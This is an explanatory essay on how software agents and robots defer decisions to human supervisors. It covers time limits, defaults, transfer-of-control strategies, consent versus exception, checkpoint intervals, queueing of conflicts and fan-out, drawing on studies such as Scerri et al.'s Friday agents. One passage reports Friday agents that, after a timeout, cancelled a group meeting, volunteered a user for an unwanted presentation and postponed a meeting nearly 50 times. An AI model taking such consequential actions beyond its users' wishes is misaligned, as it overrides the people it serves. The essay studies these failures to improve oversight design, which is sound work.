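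### Better timing without less work

A machine's advice can affect controllers' decisions without making the job feel easier. In the United States, sectors often have a second controller who assists the one at the radar. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) compared giving advice to both controllers, to the assistant only, and to neither. Twelve controllers worked 50-minute sessions in which traffic rose from about a third of the sector's normal limit to one and a half times that limit.

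The advice made no significant difference to controllers' workload ratings, or to the time and distance that aircraft flew in the sector, but controllers resolved conflicts earlier with it. Without advice, they made their last change of course, altitude or speed to resolve a conflict an average of 6.4 minutes before the expected loss of separation. This rose to 9.0 minutes when only the assistant had the advice, and 8.5 minutes when both controllers did. The share of expected conflicts that came within six minutes and six nautical miles of a loss of separation, according to the conflict probe, fell from 62% without advice to 24% and 23% respectively.

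The report's summary also says that advice reduced short-term conflict alerts, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.108). Two losses of separation occurred without advice and two when only the assistant had it.

Controllers rejected some resolutions because the software had left out a rule they knew, not because of personal style. Aircraft flying in opposite directions normally use different altitudes, but the software sometimes recommended an altitude meant for traffic going the other way. Controllers ignored the recommendation and chose another altitude, which took extra time.

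All the controllers rated the tool useful, though some found it less useful when they were very busy. They also said they had received too little training. Their workload ratings fell from day to day, more steeply with advice than without it. Hah and colleagues expect that a longer study would have found a reduction in workload, and they may be right, but three days of testing can't establish it.

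### How much one choice reveals

These experiments complicate any comparison between a rule and a supervisor. When their choices differ, the rule may be wrong, or the supervisor may resolve the same conflict differently on different days.

Suppose a supervisor repeatedly faces the same two options and picks the favourite with probability q each time, independently of earlier choices. Two of the supervisor's choices then match with probability

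q² + (1 − q)².

If a supervisor repeats their previous choice 75% of the time, the probability q that they pick their favourite option is about 0.85. A rule that always picked the favourite would then match about 85% of the supervisor's new choices, while a rule that copied their previous choice would match only 75%. Some disagreement with the supervisor therefore doesn't prove that a rule is bad.

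The figure of 0.75 comes from MUFASA and is only a rough guide, because controllers can accept solutions they didn't choose. They accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, for example. If they had solved each conflict again without advice, they might have repeated their own solution less than 75% of the time.

A single choice also can't show how strong a preference is. With no prior information about which option the supervisor favours, one choice identifies the favourite with probability q, which is 85% for the supervisor above but only 60% for someone with a weak preference (q = 0.6). Three identical choices in a row would raise that 60% only to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%.

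An operator's single decision to send drone B to the pad first is therefore little reason to rewrite the rule. The team could show the operator the same conflict again some weeks later, with the map rotated and the drones renamed, and ask for the reason each time. If the choice changes but the reason stays the same, such as "don't force an aircraft down", the reason is a better basis for a rule than the choice. If both change and every option is safe, the operator may not mind which drone goes first.

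## Time limits, defaults and transfer of the decision

After the software prompts the operator to choose which drone should charge first, it can wait for the answer, act on a default after a set time, gain more time for the decision, or pass the decision to someone else. Waiting drains drone B's battery, while a default may send the wrong drone to the pad.

### An assistant that cancelled the wrong meeting

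*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a system of software agents that a research group at the University of Southern California used for its own office chores. Ten people used it heavily from June to December 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. Friday's hardest regular decision was whether to tell the other attendees that its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer, but might be away from the screen when Friday asked.

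The first version of Friday learned from each user's answers when to decide alone and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday acted by itself.

This helped but also caused new failures. When the limit expired, one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third followed a learned rule and postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, 5 minutes at a time.

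The time limit was the same whatever Friday was about to do. Wrongly cancelling a meeting for everyone is a much bigger mistake than wrongly postponing it by a few minutes, so it makes sense to wait longer before cancelling.

### When it pays to wait

We can use a small model to find what the time limit should depend on. Suppose the supervisor's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the software has already waited. Each minute of delay adds a loss of c. If the supervisor hasn't replied by time T, the software applies a default, which is wrong with probability p and then causes a loss L. For now, assume that the supervisor's answer is always right.

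The probability of no reply by time T is exp(−T/m), and the average delay is m(1 − exp(−T/m)). The expected cost is therefore

cm(1 − exp(−T/m)) + pL exp(−T/m) = cm + exp(−T/m)(pL − cm).

If pL is greater than cm, the cost falls as T increases, so the software should wait for the supervisor. If pL is less than cm, the cost rises with T, so the software should use the default at once. With m = 2, c = 1 and L = 10, the expected costs are:

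| Default applied after | Default wrong 30% of the time | Default wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 minute | 2.61 | 1.39 |
| 2 minutes | 2.37 | 1.63 |
| 5 minutes | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| Never | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In this model, a compromise time limit such as 2 minutes is never the best choice. After 5 minutes of silence, the average remaining wait is still 2 minutes, so waiting is still the best choice if it was at the start.

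If the supervisor's decision is wrong with probability s, waiting is better than using the default only when (p − s)L is greater than cm. In the table, waiting was better when the default was wrong 30% of the time, but it would not be if the supervisor were wrong 15% of the time, because (0.30 − 0.15) × 10 = 1.5, which is less than 2.

How long the software should wait also depends on whether the supervisor may never have seen the question. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent that asks by email may not know whether the user has read the message. Suppose 10% of questions go unseen and the supervisor answers the others in 2 minutes on average. The longer the software waits without an answer, the more likely it is that the supervisor hasn't seen the question. If the default is wrong 30% of the time, the software should in this case stop waiting after about 3 minutes. A confirmation that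 the message has appeared on the supervisor's screen would remove some of this doubt.

### When delay grows costlier with time

The cost of each minute of delay can rise with time. For example, people waiting in a meeting room may not mind a one-minute delay, but a twenty-minute delay uses up part of their morning. When the cost per minute rises, the software should keep waiting only while that cost is below pL/m, which is the expected loss from the default multiplied by the chance per minute of a reply that would prevent it.

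Suppose the loss per minute of waiting starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 each minute. With m = 2 and L = 10 as before, the software should wait 3 minutes if the default is wrong 30% of the time and 1 minute if it is wrong 10% of the time. A time limit is now better than either acting at once or waiting indefinitely. In the first case, the expected loss is 1.55 with the time limit, compared with 3 for acting at once and 2 for waiting indefinitely.

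Scerri and colleagues reach a more general version of the same conclusion. If the harm from delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask the user should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. Taking it back becomes more attractive if that harm grows faster, the user becomes less likely to reply, or the agent's decision would be nearly as good as the user's.

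The charging pad has a sharper deadline. Drone B can circle for 4 minutes and still reach the pad, so delay does little harm until then and a great deal afterwards. The software should wait for the operator until just before the 4 minutes are up. An operator who replies in 2 minutes on average will have answered by then 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, "B first" is the better default because the operator can still call B off the pad.

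### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues replaced Friday's fixed time limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that continues until someone makes the decision. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A step marked D gains time by changing arrangements with other people, for instance by postponing a meeting. HDA means that the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, and decides alone if there is still no reply.

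Their model gives each strategy an expected value. For "ask, then decide alone at time T", it is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)].

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until t. The small model above is the special case in which W(t) = ct, Q_H = 0 and Q_A = −pL. (The full version also lets the quality of each decision change with time, because the agent may learn more while it waits.)

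An action that gives the user more time to reply does some harm immediately, but it also returns the harm from each further minute of waiting to an earlier level. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes at the moment it should start, the next minute of waiting does only as much harm as a minute did 15 minutes before the meeting. The action is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm from waiting than it causes. It helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who almost never replies won't use the extra time and one who replies quickly doesn't need it.

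Sending B to the pad while the operator is still deciding would also give the operator more time. After B charges for a few minutes, it no longer has to land, and A still has battery left. However, B would use up part of A's 20 minutes.

To compare strategies for Friday, the researchers estimated that users took 5 minutes on average to reply at a workstation and an hour through a handheld device. They assumed that the penalty for waiting rose exponentially. The table gives some of the expected values they calculated; higher is better.

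| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone at once | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, postpone, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user outside the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user outside the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

In these four cases, waiting indefinitely scored between −277 and about −2 × 10¹⁷. Losses this large result from the assumed exponential growth and shouldn't be taken literally. The other columns are more informative. Asking first helped a lot when the user was in the office, but not at all when the user was away and many people were waiting. Postponing made almost no difference in the first and third rows, and in the last its harm far outweighed its benefit.

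Friday couldn't follow a single row of this table, because users moved around. The developers therefore used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and reward of each outcome. A standard algorithm finds the best action for every situation. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations, defined by factors such as the time, the user's location, any reply, and how often Friday had already postponed the meeting. The reward settings ruled out a fourth postponement and heavily penalized larger errors, such as wrongly cancelling a meeting.

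Users could also set limits that Friday had to obey. Some users prohibited it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them in situations where they knew they would answer, such as when they were in their office at the time of the meeting.

Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. None of the serious mistakes of the first version recurred. These results are encouraging, but the developers were among the users, and no group used another method at the same time. Scerri and colleagues also acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one.

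When the researchers varied the penalty for postponing a meeting in the model, Friday most often asked a person to decide when the penalty was intermediate. It could postpone without much risk when the penalty was low, and rule out postponing when it was very high. An operator who escalates only the highest-stakes conflicts could therefore miss cases in which a person's judgment is more useful, because a high penalty may make the right answer obvious.

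A fixed plan is good enough if circumstances hardly change. The group also used agents to auction the job of presenting at its research meetings, and an agent or the human team leader had to decide when to stop taking bids. The meetings and the pattern of bids varied little, and the researchers found that they could replace the whole decision process with three lines of code that gave the leader a chance to choose and then closed the auction. In three past auctions, the simple version would have closed with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the original.

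### Passing the question to another person

A strategy can also include several people. Suppose an operator's shift leader takes 4 minutes on average to answer and is never wrong, while a deputy takes 1 minute and is wrong 15% of the time. If every minute of delay adds the same loss c, the expected loss from leaving the question with one person is cm + sL, where m is that person's average response time in minutes, s is their error rate and L is the loss from a mistake. If c = 1 and L = 10, the expected loss is 4 with the leader and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 with the deputy, so the question should go to the deputy. If L = 30, the expected loss with the deputy is 5.5, and the leader is the better choice.

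When a delay does more harm the longer it lasts, it can make sense to try the leader briefly, then the deputy, and then use the default. Scerri and colleagues tested how often such sequences help by generating random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers. Each group included an agent that could answer instantly but made the worst decisions. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. If the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most competent member and wait. If it grew quickly, the best strategy was usually to give that member a short time and then let the agent decide.

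The simulation considered one decision at a time and let the agent ask only one decision maker at a time. In practice, every question passed to the deputy may delay the deputy's answers to other questions, and these queues need a separate model.

Agents based on language models may also have to judge when to hand over a decision. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), using a small maze with two figures, one controlled by a language model and the other by a person. Either figure could reach the target, but only one could move per turn, and the model chose which. Three models that could solve the maze well alone gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person in about 60% to 65% of moves, whichever figure was closer.

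An agent may ask many questions because it can't tell which ones need a person. The evidence is limited because the only participants were four of the researchers. A person's move also took exactly one turn, like the model's, so the games didn't test whether a model would allow for a slow reply.

### When the supervisor's answer may be wrong

Friday's decision process treated any reply from the user as correct. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) dropped this assumption for a simulated disaster in which a human incident commander and six fire-engine agents divide the engines among several fires. The commander may see the whole situation but not what each engine faces. In earlier tests with the same simulator, human advice sometimes worsened the team's results.

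In RIAACT, either the agents or the human holds the decision at any moment. Whoever holds it can make it or transfer it to the other side. If the other side disagrees with a decision, the team can carry it out anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. Each of these steps takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team earns a reward only if it finishes before the deadline.

RIAACT calculates the value of each action as a continuous function of the time left, and the team switches actions when the curves for two of them cross. The best choice can change within a fraction of a second, so a planner that divides time into coarse steps may miss the change, while very fine steps produce too many situations to calculate.

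In one example, the human took an average of 3 seconds to decide, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the agents took 0.5 seconds. If the human held the decision, the best policy was to leave it with the human while more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline, then transfer it to the agents. If the agents held it, the best policy was to transfer it to the human only if more than 3.9 seconds remained. If the human disagreed with a decision the agents had made, it was best to try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remained, because this took an average of 9 seconds and could take much longer.

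Schurr and colleagues then tested RIAACT in the full disaster simulator. The agents disagreed with a simulated human's decision, with 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control. The researchers assumed that half of such objections were useful. Over 50 runs for each setting, RIAACT saved more buildings than either always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision.

The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. It was smallest, though still statistically significant (p = 0.016), when resolution took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2. If resolution times are normally distributed, the chance of resolving a disagreement within 8.7 seconds is only about 5% in that case. The researchers also tested a standard deviation of 6 with the same average, which raises the chance to about 29%. An operator who sets time limits should therefore measure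 how much reply times vary as well as their average.

No real commander took part, so the results depend on the assumed reply times and on how often the objections were useful. The paper says that resolving a disagreement leads to higher rewards, but its published figures give a human decision 7.5 if the agents disagree with it and only 6 if they agree. The two figures may have been swapped in print.

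### Consent and exception compared

If the supervisor doesn't respond, a system under management by consent doesn't act, while one under management by exception does. Failing to act can also cause harm. If the operator has to approve every landing on the pad and doesn't answer, neither drone charges and drone B comes down in a field.

Two experiments with simulated vehicles support different conclusions. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had a single operator control several remotely operated vehicles in a target-acquisition task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that management by consent had clear performance advantages over both management by exception and manual control.

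Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) obtained better results with management by exception in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. At MIT, 12 participants each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy 19 targets within set times. Orders changed during the mission, so an aircraft might be about to fire on a target that commanders had just removed from the list. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 changes to the mission and one with 13.

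Three participants worked with each of four kinds of support:

| Support | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Showed the schedule as a table |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and suggested which targets to delay |
| Exception | Showed the timeline, then armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected |

The aircraft spent less time waiting for the operator with exception support than with any other type, though two of the three comparisons fell just short of statistical significance. In the busier session, mission scores were also significantly better with exception support than with active support, but not significantly better than with manual or passive support.

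The results may differ because the researchers compared different things. Mitchell and colleagues consider their active support the closest match to consent in the earlier experiment, but the operator still had to arm and fire by hand. The computer did not prepare a shot and wait for approval in any condition. Their experiment therefore can't show whether consent or exception is better for the same action.

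Participants could ask commanders to move a target's deadline, and active support, which highlighted busy periods, seems to have encouraged them to rearrange the whole schedule. They often kept requesting delays up to the last moment, when approval had become unlikely, while other aircraft needed attention. Management by exception may have performed better partly because active support was distracting.

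The detailed results don't establish the claim in the report's summary that exception led to more catastrophic errors, in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. Participants fired only eight times on targets removed from the list in the experiment, seven of them in the busier session, and the difference between the kinds of support was not statistically significant (p = 0.878). The researchers saw a tendency towards more errors with exception, but also with manual control, where aircraft fired only on the operator's command. Each group had three people, so one careless participant could have produced this pattern.

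The risk is still plausible, and in the waiting model it depends on how long the notice is compared with the time a supervisor takes to examine an announced action. If that time averages m minutes, and the supervisor stops every wrong action they examine in time, the share of wrong actions that still go ahead after n minutes' notice is exp(−n/m). In the MIT experiment, the computer announced each shot up to 30 seconds ahead. With an average examination time of 2 minutes, 78% of wrong actions would go ahead after 30 seconds' notice, compared with 14% after 4 minutes' notice. Longer notice therefore makes management by exception safer, and it causes no delay if the software chooses its actions early enough.

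Making the supervisor notice sooner would help too. In the MIT experiment, participants' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them caused 63% of the aircraft's waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Working out what to do accounted for much less. Automatic firing didn't seem to free much attention, as participants who had it answered commanders' messages no faster than those with manual control.

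### How often to ask during a long task

A software agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, so its designer also has to decide how often it should ask the supervisor for confirmation. If the supervisor checks only at the end, an early mistake may have ruined every later step. Checking each step prevents this but takes a lot of time.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which goes wrong with probability 5%. A check takes half a minute and always finds the first mistake. The agent then has to redo that step and any later ones it has already done, which takes a minute per step, and gets them right with the supervisor's help. If the supervisor checks after every k steps and each step fails with probability q, the average number of steps to redo per check is

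k − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)/q.

This gives the following average times for the whole task:

| Confirmation | Minutes checking | Minutes redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| After every 5 steps | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| After every 10 steps | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Only at the end | 0.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 |

When mistakes are rare, the best interval between checks is roughly √(2a/(qr)) steps, where a is the time per check, q is the fraction of steps that fail, and r is the time to redo a step. Here that is 4.5 steps. The interval rises to about 10 if the agent fails on only 1% of steps instead of 5%. It also rises to about 10 if the agent still fails on 5% of steps but has to wait 2 minutes for the supervisor before each check, which brings the time per check to 2.5 minutes.

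These figures assume that the supervisor examines each step properly, but frequent requests may turn approval into a habit. They also assume that the agent can redo any step. If a step cannot be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, the supervisor should check just before it, even if the last check was one step earlier.

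## How conflict frequency becomes decision load

A supervisor who needs 90 seconds to settle a conflict can settle at most 40 in an hour. Whether that is enough depends on how many agents there are and how often their tasks conflict. The number of conflicts can grow much faster than the number of agents.

### From pairs of agents to hours of work

Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair conflicts r times an hour on average, the number of conflicts per hour is

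λ = r × n(n − 1)/2.

The supervisor's utilization U, the share of their time spent on requests, is λ multiplied by the average time per decision, s. The table assumes one conflict per pair every two hours (r = 0.5) and 90 seconds per decision.

| Agents | Pairs | Conflicts per hour | Utilization | Average wait before the supervisor starts | Decisions that take over 4 minutes, including the wait |
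|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 13% | 13 seconds | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 22.5 | 56% | 116 seconds | 31% |
| 12 | 66 | 33 | 83% | 7 minutes | 63% |
| 13 | 78 | 39 | 98% | 59 minutes | 94% |
| 14 | 91 | 45.5 | 114% | Grows without limit | Nearly all |

Doubling the team from 5 to 10 agents multiplies the conflicts by 4.5. With 14 agents, each hour brings 68 minutes of work.

The last two columns come from a standard model of a queue. Conflicts arrive at random, independently of each other. The supervisor takes them one at a time, in order of arrival, and the decision times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The average wait is then

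sU / (1 − U),

and the probability that a conflict is still undecided t after the alert is exp(−(1 − U)t/s). As U approaches 1, the divisor 1 − U approaches zero, which is why one extra agent matters so much more at 12 than at 5. (These are long-run averages. With 13 agents, the queue would need many days of continuous work to build up to a 59-minute wait, so the average over one shift would be shorter.)

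At the charging pad, the operator has 4 minutes to decide. About one in ten of these decisions would come too late with 5 drones in the team, and nearly one in three with 10. An operator who chose a time limit and a default for a small team should therefore recheck them when the team grows.

With 14 agents, the backlog would eventually stop growing because drones would land or the software would apply its default. But a supervisor who can settle only 40 of 45.5 conflicts an hour leaves at least 12% of them to the default. With 20 agents and 95 conflicts an hour, the default would settle at least 58%, although the rule in the operating manual might still be that a person decides.

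### What the calculation leaves out

The figures in the table are for a supervisor with no other duties. If other duties take up 30% of the supervisor's time, in tasks about as long as resolving a conflict, utilization with 10 agents rises from 56% to 86% and the average wait rises from about 2 minutes to more than 9.

False alerts also take time. Suppose there are two false alerts for every real conflict, roughly the proportion in the earlier monitor example, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one. That adds 40 seconds per real conflict, which raises the supervisor's utilization with 10 agents to 81%.

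The wait can be shorter than the model predicts. If every decision took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait with 10 agents would be 58 seconds instead of 116, because no conflict would have to wait behind an unusually long decision. Agents may also stop causing new conflicts while they wait for a decision. And one decision sometimes settles several conflicts. When three drones need the same pad, there are three conflicting pairs, but the supervisor has to work out only one order.

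The results depend most on the assumption that r stays the same as the team grows. This is reasonable if all the agents share one pad or one small work area. If the operator spreads them out so that each meets only four others, only 2n pairs can conflict. In that case, 14 agents cause 14 conflicts an hour instead of 45.5, and utilization is 35%.

Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, describe a crowded workspace where robot arms pick up blocks from around a small grid and place them in its cells. They listed the possible choices of block and cell and calculated how often the straight paths of two arms would cross. The rate was 28.4% for two robots and up to 61.2% for three, and they say it is higher still for four.

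These numbers are close to what independent pairs would give. If each of three pairs has a 28.4% chance of crossing, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.716³, or 63%. The same calculation gives 87% for the six pairs among four robots. The supervisor's load, however, depends on the number of crossings, which keeps growing as robots are added, even when the chance of at least one crossing is near 100%. On these assumptions, the average number of crossing pairs is 0.28 with two robots, 0.85 with three and 1.7 with four.

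According to the paper's abstract, its method reduced the probability of robots getting stuck from up to 61.2% to zero in experiments. The 61.2% is the calculated chance that paths cross, assuming every crossing leaves the robots stuck, rather than an observed failure rate. In one demonstration without the method, two robots did stall after about 25 seconds and still hadn't finished after 150 seconds.

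The software settles the stalls with a priority rule, without human help. A robot that is gripping or releasing a block close to another robot goes first, as does one within 6 centimetres of its target. Otherwise, the software picks a robot at random, favouring those it has picked less often. The chosen robot heads straight for its goal while the others only keep out of its way. Zhang and colleagues saw no unresolved stalls with up to two real arms or up to four simulated ones.

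Even so, adding robots eventually slowed the work. When each robot kept to its own part of the grid, two robots finished sooner than one, but larger teams took longer because the space was too small for them. A fast rule can relieve the supervisor of resolving conflicts, but the agents still lose time giving way to each other.

### How much a rule takes off the supervisor

If a rule settles 80% of the conflicts among the 14 agents, the supervisor receives 9.1 conflicts an hour instead of 45.5. Utilization drops from 114% to 23%, and the average wait is 27 seconds.

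This assumes that the escalated conflicts take as long as the others, which is doubtful because a good rule settles the easy ones. Suppose 80% of conflicts are easy and take 60 seconds each, and 20% are hard and take 210, which gives the same 90-second average. If the rule settles only the easy ones, the supervisor handles 9.1 hard conflicts an hour at 210 seconds each, and utilization is 53%. With the same kind of queue, the average wait is about 4 minutes. To estimate what a rule will save, an operator should time the decisions that the rule would leave to the supervisor.

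A rule also raises the maximum team size, but by less than one might expect. At 90 seconds per decision, the supervisor in the example can just keep up with 13 agents. If a rule settles four fifths of the conflicts and the rest still take 90 seconds each, the limit rises to 28. That team has five times as many conflicts but is only about twice as large, because conflicts grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

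### Fan-out

Researchers who study human-robot teams have mostly calculated capacity from the attention each robot needs by itself. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with neglect time, the time a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working well again. If NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time, each robot takes up the fraction

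IT / (IT + NT)

of the person's time. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once, is the inverse of this fraction:

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

A drone that needs 1 minute of attention after every 19 minutes of flying alone takes up 5% of the operator's time, so its fan-out, the number of such drones one operator can handle, is 20. A car needs almost constant attention, so a driver's fan-out is about 1.

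A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Greater autonomy can also fail to save time. A robot that takes orders written in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take longer than the time saved.

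Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing a robot that needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. They expected the total to rise with the number of robots, since the operator would have more robots to check and more situations to keep apart.

Olsen and Wood found that testing a robot by itself overestimated its neglect time. Human operators often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore measured activity time, the time a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divided it by interaction time.

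### Adding the time that agents spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to a robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Wait time (WT) includes the time a vehicle waits while the operator is busy with another one, and the time before the operator notices that it needs attention. For the drone with a fan-out of 20, an average wait of 1 minute reduces the fan-out to 10.5, and an average wait of 3 minutes reduces it to 5.75.

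Cummings and Mitchell estimated the effect using data from the MIT experiment with simulated aircraft described earlier. In the busier session, accounting for waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of support, with the smallest reduction under management by exception. Operators took an average of 264 seconds to notice a problem, while the wait in the queue averaged 35 seconds.

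The predictions were bound to fall, because any wait makes the new formula's result smaller. The size of the fall is the useful finding, but it comes from three participants for each kind of support. Every participant had four aircraft, so the experiment couldn't check the predictions against larger or smaller teams. Cummings and Mitchell describe the formula as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

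The new formula also no longer shows how busy the operator is. A vehicle waiting unnoticed takes up none of the operator's time, so the operator could in principle handle more vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait against capacity because the waiting vehicle isn't doing its job, which makes sense for estimating how many vehicles can stay productive.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve participants directed teams of 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. The maze "blew up" at the end of each eight-minute session, destroying any robot still inside. Participants scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot destroyed.

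Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller teams did. Crandall and Cummings conclude that the best size was between four and six, and they compared this with four ways of predicting it:

| Method | Predicted fan-out |
|---|---|
| Average number of robots active at once | Rose with the size of the team measured; about 4 when measured with eight robots |
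| NT/IT + 1 | Rose with the size of the team measured; between 4 and 6 only when measured with six or eight robots |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Similar for every team size, but too low |
| A model that also includes how well robots perform with and without attention | 3 when measured with two, four or eight robots; 5 with six |

The basic formula failed because neglect time varied with the number of robots. Participants with only two robots had time to interfere, so they kept changing routes and cut the neglect periods short. With more robots, they left each one alone for longer. Interaction time hardly changed, and was about 2 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, contrary to what Olsen and Wood expected. A designer who applies the formula to times measured with two robots may therefore underestimate how many robots a person could handle.

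### What conflicts do to fan-out

Crandall and Cummings assumed that the robots had independent tasks, and Cummings and Mitchell assumed the same of their aircraft. Fan-out depends on this assumption because the formula multiplies the attention that one robot needs by the number of robots, which leaves out conflicts, since no robot would cause one by itself. Olsen and Goodrich describe one such conflict, in which robots starting from the same corner run into each other, limiting how many are useful. They treat this as a limit of the task that obscures the quality of the interface.

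Adding the two kinds of work shows the difference. If each agent alone has a fan-out of F, the supervisor's utilization is

U = n/F + rs × n(n − 1)/2,

with s in hours. Take drones with F = 20 and the conflicts from the first table. Nine of them need 45% of the operator's time individually and another 45% for their conflicts, 90% in all. Ten need 106%. The operator can therefore keep up with 9 drones, less than half the number that fan-out suggests.

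Conflicts also make neglect time harder to define. Drone A could fly on its own for 20 minutes, but if drone B arrives at the pad, A needs a decision after 5. Testing A alone would not reveal this, so a designer who wants a realistic neglect time has to measure it with the other agents present and competing for the same resources.

Even agents with independent tasks can compete for the supervisor's attention. In the MIT experiment, the four aircraft had their own targets, but the schedule sometimes required several of them to arm or fire at the same time. These overlaps count as conflicts under the definition used here.

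### Experiments that vary how often a person must decide

In the MIT experiment, aircraft waited significantly longer, both in the queue and for the operator to notice them, when the mission changed 13 times instead of 7. The time operators took to handle an aircraft once they had turned to it didn't differ significantly between sessions. Queues produce this pattern, because more requests of the same length lead to longer waits. With so few participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in handling time.

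Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied the frequency of requests more directly. One operator supervised several kinds of unmanned vehicle, whose software divided the tasks among them and periodically prompted the operator to consider a new plan. The researchers compared three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning can cause high workload and worsen the whole system's performance. A follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, summarises the result as higher workload and lower performance with more frequent prompts.

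Operators didn't always make decisions as often as they were prompted, though. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) explain in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that operators in the earlier experiment could replan whenever they chose. Some ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative, which, according to Cummings and colleagues, increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Part of the harm therefore came from how people responded to the prompts. Participants with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and got better results, while poor performance went with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft.

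People can also use this freedom well. Clare, Maere and Cummings report that operators in their own study successfully regulated how often they switched between tasks to keep their workload moderate. Delaying a switch is easier when the request is to consider a better schedule, which can usually wait, than when two drones need the same pad and one is about to run out of power.

None of this establishes how often conflicts must occur before a rule does better than a person. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, participants had to handle the mission changes under every kind of support. Crandall and Cummings varied the number of robots but had no condition in which a fixed rule directed them. To find that rate, an experiment would need to present the same conflicts at several rates, have a rule settle them in some sessions and a person in others, and compare the outcomes. It would also need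 to measure whether people's decisions get worse as requests multiply, since the queue model only represents delays in those decisions.

### The 70% limit

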